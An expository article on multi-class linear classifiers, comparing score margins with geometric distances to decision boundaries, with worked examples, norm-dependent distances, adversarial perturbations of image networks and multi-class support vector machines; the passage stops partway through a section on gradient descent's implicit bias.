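# Margins of multi-class linear classifiers and the distance to a deep network's decision boundary

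## Linear classifiers, decision regions and convolutional networks

In machine learning, a classifier is a function that assigns an input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "cat" or "ship". It divides the space of all possible inputs into regions, one for each class. The distance from an input to the edge of its region, a kind of margin, is the size of the smallest change to the input that alters its assigned class.

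Margins are simplest for linear classifiers, where the boundary between any two classes is flat and a short formula gives the distance from an input to that boundary. Most modern image classifiers are deep neural networks, whose boundaries bend and have no comparable formula. But a deep network usually ends in a linear classifier, so the linear theory applies exactly to its last step. Much of the research on margins is about how far conclusions about that last step carry over to the whole network.

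### Scores and decision regions

Let an input be a vector x of d numbers, and let there be L classes. A linear classifier has, for each class k, a weight vector w_k of the same length as x and a single number b_k, the bias. From these it computes a score for each class, also known as a logit:

f_k(x) = w_k·x + b_k

Here w_k·x is the inner product, the sum of the products of matching coordinates. The classifier returns the class with the highest score. Duda, Hart and Stork, in the textbook chapter *Linear Discriminant Functions*, call this a "linear machine" and leave the label undefined where two classes tie for first place. Some papers, such as *Polynomial-Time Robust Multiclass Linear Classification under Gaussian Marginals* (Diakonikolas, Iakovidis and Ma, 2026), omit the biases. This doesn't limit how the classifier can label inputs, because a bias is the weight on an extra input coordinate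 that always equals 1.

The decision region of class k is the set of points that receive label k. Class k beats class j wherever

(w_k − w_j)·x + (b_k − b_j) > 0.

The pairwise boundary of k and j is the set of points where the left side equals zero, meaning the two scores are equal. If the two weight vectors differ, this boundary is a hyperplane (a line in two dimensions, a plane in three) perpendicular to w_k − w_j. A point with label k must lie on the k side of L − 1 such hyperplanes, one for each other class. The region for k is therefore an intersection of L − 1 half-spaces, a convex polyhedron with at most L − 1 flat faces that may extend to infinity.

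Bishop and Bishop (2024), in *Single-layer Networks*, use the linearity of the scores to prove that each decision region is convex. Suppose two points u and v both receive label k. At any point λu + (1 − λ)v on the segment between them, each class's score is the same weighted average of its scores at u and v. The score of class k is highest at both ends, so it is also highest everywhere in between. A linear classifier therefore cannot give one label to two disconnected regions of inputs, which limits what it can learn.

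A decision region has at most L − 1 faces. Each pairwise boundary is an infinite hyperplane, but it separates two regions only where its two classes score higher than all the others, and some pairs of regions do not touch at all. A classifier for the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet photograph collection has 499,500 pairwise boundaries. Each class is involved in 999 of them, but its region may border on only a few. A class can also have no region. If its weights and bias are the averages of those of the other classes, its score is always the average of theirs and can never be the highest. This geometry also affects learning. For more than three classes, the strongest guarantee that Diakonikolas and colleagues prove depends partly on how much probability lies along the interface between each pair of classes.

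Another way to build a multi-class classifier from linear parts is to train a two-class separator for every pair of classes and let the separators vote, but Bishop and Bishop show that this leaves some regions with no clear winner. A single set of scores avoids this because if class 1 scores higher than class 2, and class 2 scores higher than class 3, then class 1 also scores higher than class 3.

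### A three-class example

For example, a two-dimensional classifier with three classes might have zero biases and weight vectors w₁ = (3, 0), w₂ = (2, 0) and w₃ = (−1, 3). The scores for a point x = (x₁, x₂) are then 3x₁, 2x₁ and −x₁ + 3x₂. The three labelled points are A = (1, 0) in class 1, B = (−1, −3) in class 2 and C = (0, 1) in class 3.

| Example | True class | f₁ | f₂ | f₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
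| A = (1, 0) | 1 | 3 | 2 | −1 |
| B = (−1, −3) | 2 | −3 | −2 | −8 |
| C = (0, 1) | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

The classifier labels all three correctly. B shows that a winning score can be negative, since only the order of the scores counts.

Classes 1 and 2 tie on the vertical axis, x₁ = 0, classes 1 and 3 on the line x₂ = (4/3)x₁, and classes 2 and 3 on the diagonal x₂ = x₁. All three lines pass through the origin, and only one half of each line separates two decision regions. The region of class 1 is the wedge to the right of the vertical axis and below the line of slope 4/3. The region of class 2 is a 45-degree wedge at the lower left, between the diagonal and the downward half of the vertical axis. Class 3 has the rest of the plane, a wedge of about 172 degrees.

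Example C lies on the vertical axis, where classes 1 and 2 both score zero. This tie doesn't affect its label because class 3 scores higher. On the upper half of the axis, the pairwise boundary between classes 1 and 2 runs through the interior of class 3's region, so it doesn't separate any decision regions there.

### Two changes that alter no decision

Different weights can produce the same regions. Adding a fixed vector v to every class's weight vector changes each score at x by the same amount, v·x, so the order of the scores stays the same. Adding the same number to every bias also preserves the order. In the example, adding (−2, 0) to all three weight vectors turns them into (1, 0), (0, 0) and (−3, 3). The scores of A drop from 3, 2 and −1 to 1, 0 and −3, and every label in the plane stays the same. Class 2 still has the highest score in its wedge even though its weight vector now has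 length zero, so we can't infer anything about a class's region from the length of its weight vector alone. Duda and colleagues likewise point out that the regions depend on the differences between weight vectors.

With two classes, this invariance reduces the classifier to one weight vector and one bias. Subtracting w₂ and b₂ from the weights and biases of both classes makes the second class's score zero everywhere, so the label depends only on the sign of w·x + b, where w = w₁ − w₂ and b = b₁ − b₂. Much of the theory deals with this two-class form.

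The second harmless change is to multiply all weights and all biases by the same positive number. With a factor of 10, the scores of A become 30, 20 and −10, and no boundary moves, but the classifier's apparent confidence changes. Networks commonly convert scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates each score and divides by the sum of the exponentials. For A, the original scores give class 1 a probability of 72%, and the multiplied ones give it 99.995%. The factor has to be the same for all classes, because doubling w₂ alone would raise the second score of A from 2 to 4 and change its predicted class from 1 to 2.

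### Convolutional networks as features plus a linear layer

A convolutional neural network, or CNN, is a deep network designed mainly for images. Each of its convolutional layers slides a set of small filters across its input and computes a weighted sum at every position. The layer then adds a bias and applies a simple non-linear function, most often the rectifier or ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The output of one layer is the input of the next. After the last of these layers the image has become a vector of features, h(x), and the network applies a linear classifier to it:

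f_k(x) = w_k·h(x) + b_k

The claims above about polyhedra and invariances therefore hold in feature space, where the vectors h(x) lie, but not in image space. Romano, Aberdam and colleagues (2018) make this distinction in *Adversarial Noise Attacks of Deep Learning Architectures*, a stability analysis of CNNs, where they note that the decision surface is a hyperplane in the feature domain but not in the signal domain.

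A boundary that is flat in feature space can be bent in input space. For example, a single ReLU step maps the input (x₁, x₂) to the features max(0, x₁) and max(0, x₂). Suppose the boundary in feature space is the straight line where the two features add up to 1. In input space, this boundary runs horizontally along x₂ = 1 while x₁ is negative, slopes down from (0, 1) to (1, 0), and then drops vertically along x₁ = 1. The region where the features add up to more than 1 is convex in feature space but not in input space. The ReLU step also fails to preserve distances, since the inputs (−1, 0) and (−5, 0) are four units apart but have identical features.

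Decision regions can also be disconnected. Duda and colleagues map a single number x to the features (1, x, x²) and apply the weights (−1, 1, 2). One plane divides the feature space in two, but the score −1 + x + 2x² is positive when x < −1 and when x > 0.5, so one class's region consists of two separate intervals on the line.

As Walker, Humayun and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis*, a ReLU network partitions its input space into polyhedral cells and computes a single linear map plus a constant on each. Within one cell, the network is a linear classifier with flat boundaries. These boundaries change direction where cells meet, so the network's "curved" decision boundaries are made of many flat pieces. According to the survey *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023), each decision region is a union of polyhedra and can be disconnected only if some layer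 is wider than the input.

*The Robustness of Deep Networks* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2017) reviews experiments in which each decision region of a trained image classifier was a single connected piece with a complicated shape. Near natural images, the boundary was almost flat along most directions and strongly curved along a few. A linear approximation can therefore work well close to an image, but the few curved directions prevent it from providing a guarantee.

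### Norms and adversarial perturbations

A norm measures how large a change to an input is. For a perturbation r with coordinates r₁, …, r_d, the Euclidean or ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared coordinates. The ℓ1 norm is the sum of their absolute values, and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute value. The vector (−1, −3) has ℓ1 norm 4, ℓ2 norm about 3.16 and ℓ∞ norm 3.

The norms differ much more in high dimensions, so a distance to a decision boundary means little unless the norm is specified. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, usually scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Shifting each number by 4/255, or four steps on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels, gives a perturbation with an ℓ∞ norm of 0.016 and an ℓ2 norm of about 6.1.

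Interest in these distances grew after Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that imperceptible changes to an image could make a well-performing network misclassify it. To find these altered images, which they called adversarial examples, they looked for the perturbation r of smallest ℓ2 norm that, when added to an image x, gives x + r a chosen wrong label and keeps every pixel between 0 and 1. This problem is hard to solve exactly for a deep network, so they solved it approximately. If any wrong label is allowed, the smallest norm is what Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, call the robustness of the classifier at x. It is also the input-space margin, the size of the smallest change to the raw input that changes the predicted label.

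The direction of a perturbation matters more than its size. On MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, Szegedy and colleagues reduced the accuracy of a network with two hidden layers to 0% with an average distortion of 0.058 per pixel. Larger random noise, of size 0.1, caused it no errors. A linear softmax classifier needed almost the same adversarial distortion, 0.062. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) therefore disputed the common view that adversarial examples are a flaw peculiar to deep networks.

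The input's high dimension partly explains why the boundary is so close. When a weight vector w points in a random direction in d dimensions, the score w·x is typically only about 1/√d of its largest possible value, ‖w‖‖x‖. Moving along w changes the score fastest, so a step of length about ‖x‖/√d is enough to reverse its sign. Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, prove that the same order of distance suffices for two-class CNNs with random weights, and that a single gradient step finds the perturbation. For an image with 150,528 input numbers, √d is about 388, so the boundary is within a few thousandths of the image's norm, up to a constant factor. The theorem assumes a fixed number of layers and a smooth activation function, which excludes ReLU, and it does not cover how training changes the distance.

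Adversarial training, the most widely studied defence against adversarial attacks, can increase the distance from an image to the decision boundary. Developers alter the training images to fool the network and train it to classify the altered versions correctly. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 networks trained in this way. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the most robust network correctly labels 93.6% of unaltered test images and 75.28% when a standard suite of attacks may shift every pixel value by up to 8/255. ImageNet is harder, and *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) reports that the accuracy of ConvNeXt-L, a large adversarially trained CNN, falls there from 78.8% to 60.1% under shifts of at most 4/255.

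Such "robust accuracy" tests margins at one fixed distance, by counting the correctly classified images for which the attacks found no boundary within that distance. The count may be too high, because an attack can miss a boundary. It also does not measure how far beyond that distance the boundary lies for the images counted.

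## Score margin and geometric margin

The scores and weights of a linear classifier give the exact distance from an input to the nearest decision boundary, whereas an attack on a deep network can only search for a nearby boundary. Researchers use "margin" for both this distance and the difference between two scores. The rival class with the smallest score difference may not be the one with the nearest boundary.

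### Two definitions

Let x be an example whose true class is u. Its score margin is the true class's score minus the highest score of any other class, or equivalently the smallest gap between the true class and a rival:

score margin = min over v ≠ u of [f_u(x) − f_v(x)]

The score margin is positive if the classifier labels x correctly and negative if another class wins. The geometric margin is the distance from x to the nearest pairwise boundary between its class and another. For a correctly labelled example it equals

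geometric margin = min over v ≠ u of [f_u(x) − f_v(x)] / ‖w_u − w_v‖

where ‖·‖ is the Euclidean norm. The formula divides each gap by the distance between the two weight vectors, and only then takes the minimum.

In the three-class example, the point A = (1, 0) belongs to class 1 and has scores 3, 2 and −1. Its gaps are 1 for class 2 and 4 for class 3, so its score margin is 1. The weight difference w₁ − w₂ is (1, 0), with length 1, and w₁ − w₃ is (4, −3), with length 5. The distance from A is 1/1 = 1 to the boundary with class 2 and 4/5 = 0.8 to the boundary with class 3, so the geometric margin is 0.8. Class 2 has the second-highest score, but the boundary with class 3 is nearer because the gap for class 3, though four times as large, can shrink five times as fast when A moves.

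The score margin has several names. *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) calls it the "logit margin", uses "margin" for the distance in input space, and explains the difference in a separate paragraph. *Does simple trump complex?* (2025), a comparison of defences against adversarial attacks, uses the same definitions. *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification* (2026) calls each single gap f_u − f_v a "pairwise margin" and uses "unnormalized" to mean that it has not been divided by the weights.

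Researchers often consider only the highest-scoring rival when they measure the distance to the boundary. This can overestimate the geometric margin but never underestimate it, because the geometric margin is the minimum over all rivals. For A, it would give a distance of 1 instead of 0.8. Jiang, Krishnan and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Networks with Margin Distributions*, measure an approximate distance to the boundary with the highest-scoring rival only. Elsayed, Krishnan and colleagues (2018), in *Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification*, train networks to keep their examples far from the boundary. They include all nine rivals for data with ten classes, but only the highest-scoring one for ImageNet, where they found that adding more increased computation without improving the results.

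The shortcut can produce a worse error if a method uses only the rival's score. *A Geometric View of Counterfactual Behavior* (2026) describes a search that starts from an example's feature vector, picks the highest-scoring alternative class and takes steps that raise that class's score until the label changes. The search is meant to provide a standardised test of whether a label change is within reach, not to measure the exact distance. Starting from A, it would move right along the horizontal axis to raise the score of class 2. This would raise the score of class 1 by three points for every two points added to class 2, so the label would never change.

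### The distance to one boundary

To derive the distance formula, let a = w_u − w_v be the weight difference and g = f_u(x) − f_v(x) the gap between the scores. Moving x by a vector r changes the gap by a·r, so x + r lies on the pairwise boundary exactly when a·r = −g.

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a·r can be no larger in size than ‖a‖‖r‖. Any r that reaches the boundary must therefore have length at least |g|/‖a‖. The vector

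r = −(g/‖a‖²) a

has exactly this length and satisfies the equation, so it is the shortest possible step. It runs perpendicular to the boundary and ends at the orthogonal projection of x onto it. For A and class 3, r is −(4/25)(4, −3) = (−0.64, 0.48), which has length 0.8. It ends at (0.36, 0.48), where classes 1 and 3 both score 1.08 and class 2 scores 0.72.

Both margins depend only on differences between weight vectors, so adding the same vector to all of them changes neither margin. *Exact Natarajan Dimension of Homogeneous Multiclass Linear Predictors* (2026) uses this to set the first class's weights to zero. In the example, subtracting (3, 0) from every weight vector leaves (0, 0), (−1, 0) and (−4, 3). The lengths of the last two vectors, 1 and 5, are the denominators in the distance formula for any point in class 1. A's new scores are 0, −1 and −4, so its gaps are 1 and 4. The paper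 also requires the weight vectors to be distinct. The distance formula needs this too, because two classes with equal weights have a constant gap and no hyperplane between them.

### Why the nearest hyperplane gives the exact distance

Part of a pairwise boundary can run through a third class's region, so it is not obvious that the distance to the nearest hyperplane equals the size of the smallest change that alters the label.

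Diakonikolas and colleagues define the effective decision boundary of classes i and j as the set of points where i and j have equal scores and no other class has a higher score. For classes 1 and 2 in the three-class example, this is the lower half of the vertical axis, including the origin.

The point D = (1, 1), which is not one of the labelled examples, has scores 3, 2 and 2, so it lies in class 1 with a gap of 1 to both rivals. Its distance is 1 to the boundary with class 2 and 0.2 to the boundary with class 3. Projecting D onto the boundary with class 2 gives (0, 1), the location of example C, deep inside class 3's region. A straight path from D to that point crosses from class 1 into class 3 a quarter of the way along. The distance of 1 is therefore not the distance to a switch to class 2, but this doesn't affect the minimum, because the boundary with class 3 is nearer.

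Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues pose the problem as finding the distance from x to the outside of its decision region, a convex polyhedron. The solution is d, the smallest distance from x to any of the hyperplanes that define the region.

- A change shorter than d cannot reach any of the hyperplanes that separate class u from a rival. Class u keeps the highest score, so the label stays the same.
- A change of length d reaches the nearest hyperplane, where u ties with some class v. It has not crossed any other hyperplane, since those are at least as far away, so no third class scores higher than u. The point lies on the effective boundary of u and v, and the smallest further step in the same direction lifts v above u.

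A hyperplane that lies outside the region of class u, or touches it only at a corner, can never be strictly the nearest, so there is no need to identify irrelevant boundaries before taking the minimum. For the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, the calculation requires computing 999 quotients and keeping the smallest. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues build their iterative DeepFool method for deep networks on this calculation.

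The formula is exact for a classifier that accepts every vector as an input. Pixel values must stay within a fixed range, and the projection onto the decision boundary may fall outside it. The smallest permitted change that reaches the boundary can then be larger than the formula's value, which is still a lower bound.

### Distances in other norms

The ℓ∞ norm is the natural measure of a perturbation when an attacker may change every pixel by a small amount. The numerator of the geometric margin is still the gap between the scores, but the denominator becomes a different norm of the weight difference.

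For a given norm ‖·‖, the dual norm of a vector a is the largest value of a·r over all r with ‖r‖ ≤ 1. The dual norm of w_u − w_v is therefore the most the score gap can change per unit of perturbation. The definition also implies that |a·r| is at most the dual norm of a times ‖r‖, and this bound replaces the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality in the derivation above. Elsayed and colleagues give a full proof that the resulting distance to the boundary is the gap divided by the dual norm of w_u − w_v. The argument about the nearest hyperplane works for any norm because it only compares lengths.

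The Euclidean norm is its own dual, and ℓ1 and ℓ∞ are dual to each other. In general, the dual of ℓp is ℓq with q = p/(p − 1). The distances for example A are as follows.

| Rival | Gap | Weight difference | ℓ2 distance | ℓ∞ distance | ℓ1 distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class 2 | 1 | (1, 0) | 1/1 = 1 | 1/1 = 1 | 1/1 = 1 |
| Class 3 | 4 | (4, −3) | 4/5 = 0.8 | 4/7 ≈ 0.57 | 4/4 = 1 |

Under ℓ∞, the smallest change that reaches class 3 moves both coordinates by 4/7 in the directions that shrink the gap, which takes A to (3/7, 4/7). Under ℓ1, which measures the total change across coordinates, the smallest change alters only the coordinate with the largest weight difference. Here that is the first coordinate, and the two rival classes are equally far from A.

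Which class is nearest can also depend on the norm. If A moves down slightly to (1, −0.2), its gap to class 3 grows to 4.6. Class 3 is still nearer than class 2 in the ℓ2 norm (0.92 versus 1), but class 2 is nearer in the ℓ1 norm (1 versus 1.15).

In high dimensions, the distance to the boundary can depend strongly on the norm. If all d coordinates of the weight difference have the same magnitude, its ℓ1 norm is √d times its ℓ2 norm, so the ℓ∞ distance is √d times smaller than the ℓ2 distance. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a boundary at ℓ2 distance 1 is then 0.0026 away in the ℓ∞ norm, which is less than the step between adjacent levels of the 256 brightness levels.

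### Rescaling and the word "distance"

Multiplying all weights and biases by ten raises the score margin of A from 1 to 10 but doesn't move any boundary. The weight differences also become ten times as long, so the distances stay at 10/10 = 1 and 40/50 = 0.8. The score margin of a linear classifier therefore can't measure robustness unless the scale of the weights is fixed.

Ordinary training can reduce the loss on correctly labelled examples by enlarging the weights, without moving any example further from a boundary. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that softmax gives to the true class. *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification* writes it in terms of the gaps alone, as the logarithm of 1 plus the sum of e^(−gap) over all rivals. For A, this loss falls from 0.33 to 0.000045 when the original weights are multiplied by ten.

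Dividing the score margin by the true class's score removes the effect of scale. *Multiclass Linear Perceptrons with Multiplicative Margins* (2026) studies a training rule that counts an example as a mistake if this quotient is below a chosen threshold. For A the quotient is 1/3, and it stays 1/3 when the weights grow tenfold. But the quotient does not measure the distance to a boundary. Adding (−2, 0) to all three weight vectors lowers the true class's score from 3 to 1 and so raises the quotient to 1, without moving any boundary. Moving A to (2, 0) doubles its distance to both boundaries but leaves the quotient at 1/3.

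With two classes, the gap in scores equals the distance to the boundary if the weight vector w = w₁ − w₂ has length 1. Support vector machines are the classic method for finding the linear boundary with the largest margin. As Elsayed and colleagues explain, these machines instead scale w and b so that the gap is exactly 1 for the training examples nearest to the boundary, whose distance from it is then 1/‖w‖.

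The habit of treating the score gap as a distance has carried over from two classes to more, where it is less safe. Romano and colleagues call the smallest gap, min f_u − f_v, the distance to the decision boundary in feature space, although they don't divide it by the weights. This is more a matter of wording than an error in their results, because the weight differences appear separately in their theorems. Wu and Yu (2019), in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness*, also call the smallest gap the distance, but they normalise each class's weight vector in the last layer.

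Even if every weight vector has length 1, the differences between them can have other lengths. Two unit vectors are 1 apart at an angle of 60 degrees, 1.41 apart at 90 degrees, and 2 apart when they point in opposite directions. The score gap between two classes can therefore be up to twice the distance to the boundary between them, and it is only a small fraction of that distance when their weight vectors are nearly parallel. The normalisation also has to be part of training. In the three-class example, normalising afterwards would turn both w₁ and w₂ into (1, 0) and erase the boundary between classes 1 and 2. *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues, 2024) notes that the score margin is proportional to the geometric margin if all pairs of weight vectors are equally far apart.

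The geometric margin also has a scale problem when the linear classifier is the last layer of a network. Jiang and colleagues point out that in a ReLU network, multiplying the weights of one layer by a constant and dividing those of the next layer by the same constant doesn't change any label. Suppose A is a feature vector in a network whose features double and whose last-layer weights halve. A moves to (2, 0), its scores are still 3, 2 and −1, and its score margin is still 1, but the weight differences are half as long, so its geometric margin doubles from 0.8 to 1.6. The input-space margin doesn't change, because the network gives every image the same scores as before.

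A distance in feature space is thus meaningful only relative to the spread of the features. Jiang and colleagues correct for this by adding up the variances of all feature coordinates over the training set and dividing each distance by the square root of the total. Doubling the features doubles both the distance and the divisor, so the quotient stays the same. The correction makes feature-space distances comparable between networks, but they still aren't distances between images.

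### Misclassified examples

A change to a correctly classified example makes it misclassified when it moves the example out of its current decision region. For a misclassified example, we can measure the distance to the edge of the wrong region or the distance to the right region. These distances are equal with two classes, because leaving the wrong region means entering the right one, but they can differ with three or more.

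Suppose the true label of A were 2. The classifier puts A in class 1, and the shortest path out of that region has length 0.8, but it leads into class 3, which is also wrong. Class 2's region is the wedge at the lower left, whose closest point to A is the origin, at distance 1. Correcting the prediction therefore requires moving A a distance of just over 1.

Wu and Yu define a signed margin that has this problem. It is the distance to the edge of the predicted region when the prediction is correct, and the negative of that distance when it is wrong. They describe the size of a negative margin as the smallest perturbation that corrects the prediction. But for A with true label 2, their margin is −0.8, and correcting the prediction takes a perturbation larger than 0.8.

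Other definitions treat mistakes differently. Jiang and colleagues use the signed distance to the boundary between the true class and the highest-scoring class, though they leave misclassified examples out of their main analysis. *MMA Training* (Ding, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) defines the margin as the smallest perturbation that makes the classifier disagree with the true label, so a point that is already misclassified has a margin of zero. If the true label of both A and D were 2, the definitions would give the following values.

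| Quantity | A = (1, 0) | D = (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Score margin | −1 | −1 |
| Signed margin of Wu and Yu | −0.8 | −0.2 |
| Signed distance of Jiang and colleagues | −1 | −1 |
| Margin of Ding and colleagues | 0 | 0 |
| Distance to the correct region | 1 | 1.41 |

For D, none of the margins equals the distance to the correct region in absolute value. To receive label 2, a point must lie on class 2's side of the boundaries with both class 1 and class 3. The nearest point to D that satisfies both conditions is the origin, where all three regions meet, at a distance of √2 ≈ 1.41.

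The order of the distances is the same for every misclassified point. Reaching the correct region requires crossing the boundary between the predicted class and the true class, so the distance to that boundary can't exceed the distance to the correct region. The distance to the edge of the predicted region is the minimum over the predicted class's boundaries with all other classes, including the true class, so it is no larger than either. The ratio of the largest distance to the smallest can be arbitrarily large. At (1, 1.3), leaving class 1 takes a change of 0.02, while reaching class 2 takes a change of 1.64.

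The distance to a chosen class's region can depend on several boundaries at once, so no single quotient gives it. *On the computation of counterfactual explanations* (2019), a survey of methods for finding the smallest change that produces a desired prediction, formulates the task as an optimisation problem of finding the closest point at which the desired class scores higher than each of the others. This is a quadratic programme with linear constraints under Euclidean distance, and a linear programme under a weighted ℓ1 distance. Standard software solves both efficiently.

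A method that uses only the boundary between two classes can move a point into a third class. *Looking in the Mirror* (2025) explains an image classifier's decisions by projecting a feature vector onto the boundary between two classes and reflecting it to the other side. Its supplement warns that other classes interfere when there are more than two. For example, reflecting A across the boundary between classes 1 and 2 gives (−1, 0), where the scores are −3, −2 and 1. Class 2 now scores higher than class 1, as intended, but the label is 3 because class 3 has the highest score.

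The same distinction applies to attacks on correctly labelled examples. An attacker who accepts any wrong label needs a change only slightly larger than the geometric margin, but one who wants a particular label, as Szegedy and colleagues did in their original search, must reach that class's region. *Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks* (2021) links the two problems by finding the closest point in each of the other classes and keeping the nearest. For D, which is in class 1, the distance is 1.41 to class 2 and 0.2 to class 3. The distances to the hyperplanes are 1 and 0.2, so the two sets of distances differ for class 2 but have the same minimum.

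## The smallest margin over classes and training examples

A guarantee for a whole training set has to hold for the example with the smallest margin, so we take the minimum over the examples as well as over the rival classes. The score margin and the geometric margin can reach this minimum at different examples.

### Two minima over a training set

Let the training examples be x_i with true classes y_i. The minimum score margin is

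O* = min over i and v ≠ y_i of [f_{y_i}(x_i) − f_v(x_i)]

and the minimum geometric margin, which is a distance, is

min over i and v ≠ y_i of [f_{y_i}(x_i) − f_v(x_i)] / ‖w_{y_i} − w_v‖.

The symbol O* comes from Romano and colleagues, who want their results to depend on the data and the classifier together rather than on a particular signal. Both minima are positive exactly when the classifier labels every example correctly and without ties. Their values for the three-class example are as follows.

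| Example | Score gaps | Score margin | Distances | Geometric margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, class 1 | 1 to class 2, 4 to class 3 | 1 | 1 and 0.8 | 0.8 |
| B, class 2 | 1 to class 1, 6 to class 3 | 1 | 1 and 1.41 | 1 |
| C, class 3 | 3 to class 1, 3 to class 2 | 3 | 0.6 and 0.71 | 0.6 |

O* is 1, attained at A and B. The minimum geometric margin is 0.6, attained at C. C's score is three times that of A or B, but C is the closest of the three to a boundary. The weight vector of class 3 is far from the other two (5 from w₁ and 4.24 from w₂), so C's lead shrinks quickly when C moves.

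A new example can lower either minimum but never raise it. If the point D = (1, 1) joins the training set with label 1, O* stays at 1 because D's score margin is 1. But D is only 0.2 from the boundary with class 3, so the minimum distance falls to a third of its former value. No distance can be smaller than O* divided by the largest weight distance, φ(W). Here that lower bound is 1/5 = 0.2, which is exactly D's distance.

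### The margin between two classes

Work on support vector machines also assigns each pair of classes a margin of 2/‖w_u − w_v‖. Hao, Nie and Wang (2024), in *Multi-class Support Vector Machine with Maximizing Minimum Margin*, credit Bredensteiner and Bennett (1999) with bringing an explicit margin into multi-class support vector machines.

The formula gives the width of a band around the pairwise boundary. The planes on which f_u − f_v equals 1 and −1 lie on either side of the boundary, each at distance 1/‖w_u − w_v‖ from it. If every example of class u or v has a gap of at least 1 over the other class, no example of either class lies between the two planes.

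The formula contains no data, so it describes the examples only if the weights are scaled so that these gaps are at least 1. Even then, it gives the full width of the empty band only if the nearest example on each side has a gap of exactly 1. The three-class example meets the first condition, since O* = 1, but does not always meet the second.

| Classes | Weight distance | 2/‖w_u − w_v‖ | Nearest examples | Actual width |
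|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 2 | A at 1, B at 1 | 2 |
| 1 and 3 | 5 | 0.4 | A at 0.8, C at 0.6 | 1.4 |
| 2 and 3 | 4.24 | 0.47 | B at 1.41, C at 0.71 | 2.12 |

The formula gives 0.4 for classes 1 and 3, but the real gap is 1.4, because A and C lead by 4 and 3 points instead of 1. The formula can also overestimate the gap. If we divide all weights by ten, O* is 0.1 and the formula gives 20 for classes 1 and 2, even though their boundary and examples have not moved.

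### Multi-class support vector machines

A two-class support vector machine finds the shortest weight vector that gives every example a gap of at least 1. Weston and Watkins (1998) and Crammer and Singer (2001) extended this to several classes in slightly different ways, and Hao and colleagues present both. For each example and each rival class, let the violation be 1 minus the gap, or zero if the gap exceeds 1. Both methods minimise a total of violations plus λ times the sum of the squared lengths ‖w_k‖², where λ is a constant the user chooses. Weston and Watkins add up an example's violations over all rival classes, while Crammer and Singer count only the largest.

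Halving all the weights reduces D's gaps to classes 2 and 3 to 0.5 each. D's penalty is then 1 under the first rule and 0.5 under the second. An example with many close rivals therefore counts for more in Weston and Watkins's machine.

If the classes are separable and λ shrinks towards zero, the violations disappear and both machines approach the same hard-margin problem, which is to minimise the sum of ‖w_k‖² subject to every gap being at least 1. Hao and colleagues object that this sum has no clear geometric meaning. They keep Weston and Watkins's violations but penalise the sum of ‖w_k − w_l‖^p over all pairs of classes. When p is very large, the longest difference dominates the sum, so the method maximises the smallest class-pair margin. With p = 2 it reduces to Weston and Watkins's method, because when the weight vectors average to zero, the sum of squared differences equals the number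 of classes times the sum of ‖w_k‖².

Making every class-pair margin as large as possible would be better still, but the boundaries are not independent. Ten classes have 45 pairwise boundaries, defined by only ten weight vectors. For any three classes, the differences between weight vectors satisfy (w₁ − w₂) + (w₂ − w₃) = w₁ − w₃, so a change that shortens one difference may lengthen another.

A second small data set shows the conflict. Let P = (0, 0) belong to class 1, Q = (2, 0) to class 2 and R = (0, 2) to class 3. Consider classifiers with biases 1, 0 and 0 and weight vectors w₁ = (0, 0), w₂ = (1, t) and w₃ = (t, 1). For any t from 0 to ½, every gap is at least 1. If only P and Q mattered, the best choice would be t = 0, which makes w₁ − w₂ as short as the constraints allow. If only Q and R mattered, it would be t = ½, which does the same for w₂ − w₃.

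| Goal | t | Sum of squared weights* | Smallest class-pair margin | Minimum distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest weights (hard margin, p = 2) | 0.5 | 1 | 1.79 | 0.89 |
| Largest smallest class-pair margin (p → ∞) | 0.27 | 1.07 | 1.93 | 0.97 |
| Largest minimum distance | 0 | 1.33 | 1.41 | 1 |

*After subtracting the average weight vector, which changes no decision.

Even the method based on the smallest class-pair margin does not achieve the largest possible minimum distance. It favors a shorter w₂ − w₃ even though Q and R are already far from their common boundary, because the formula 2/‖w₂ − w₃‖ does not depend on the size of their gaps.

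Hao and colleagues' method tied for the highest average accuracy on one of eight small data sets and led on the other seven, by 0.3 to 5.9 percentage points over the next best of seven linear methods. They chose p separately for each data set, from 1 to 8. Values around 4 generally worked best, and accuracy fell when p grew further, so focusing on the smallest margin alone did not give the best accuracy. The test data were unaltered, so these results don't show whether the classifiers also withstand larger perturbations.

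### What gradient descent maximises

Developers of deep networks rarely use support vector machines. They usually minimise cross-entropy by some form of gradient descent, often with no explicit reference to a margin. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that for a linear classifier this leads to the hard-margin solution anyway. For almost all separable data sets, from any starting point and with small enough steps, the weights after t steps are

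w_k(t) = ŵ_k log t + ρ_k(t)

where the ŵ_k solve the hard-margin problem and the ρ_k(t) stay bounded. As t grows, the first term dominates, and the direction of the weights approaches that of the ŵ_k.

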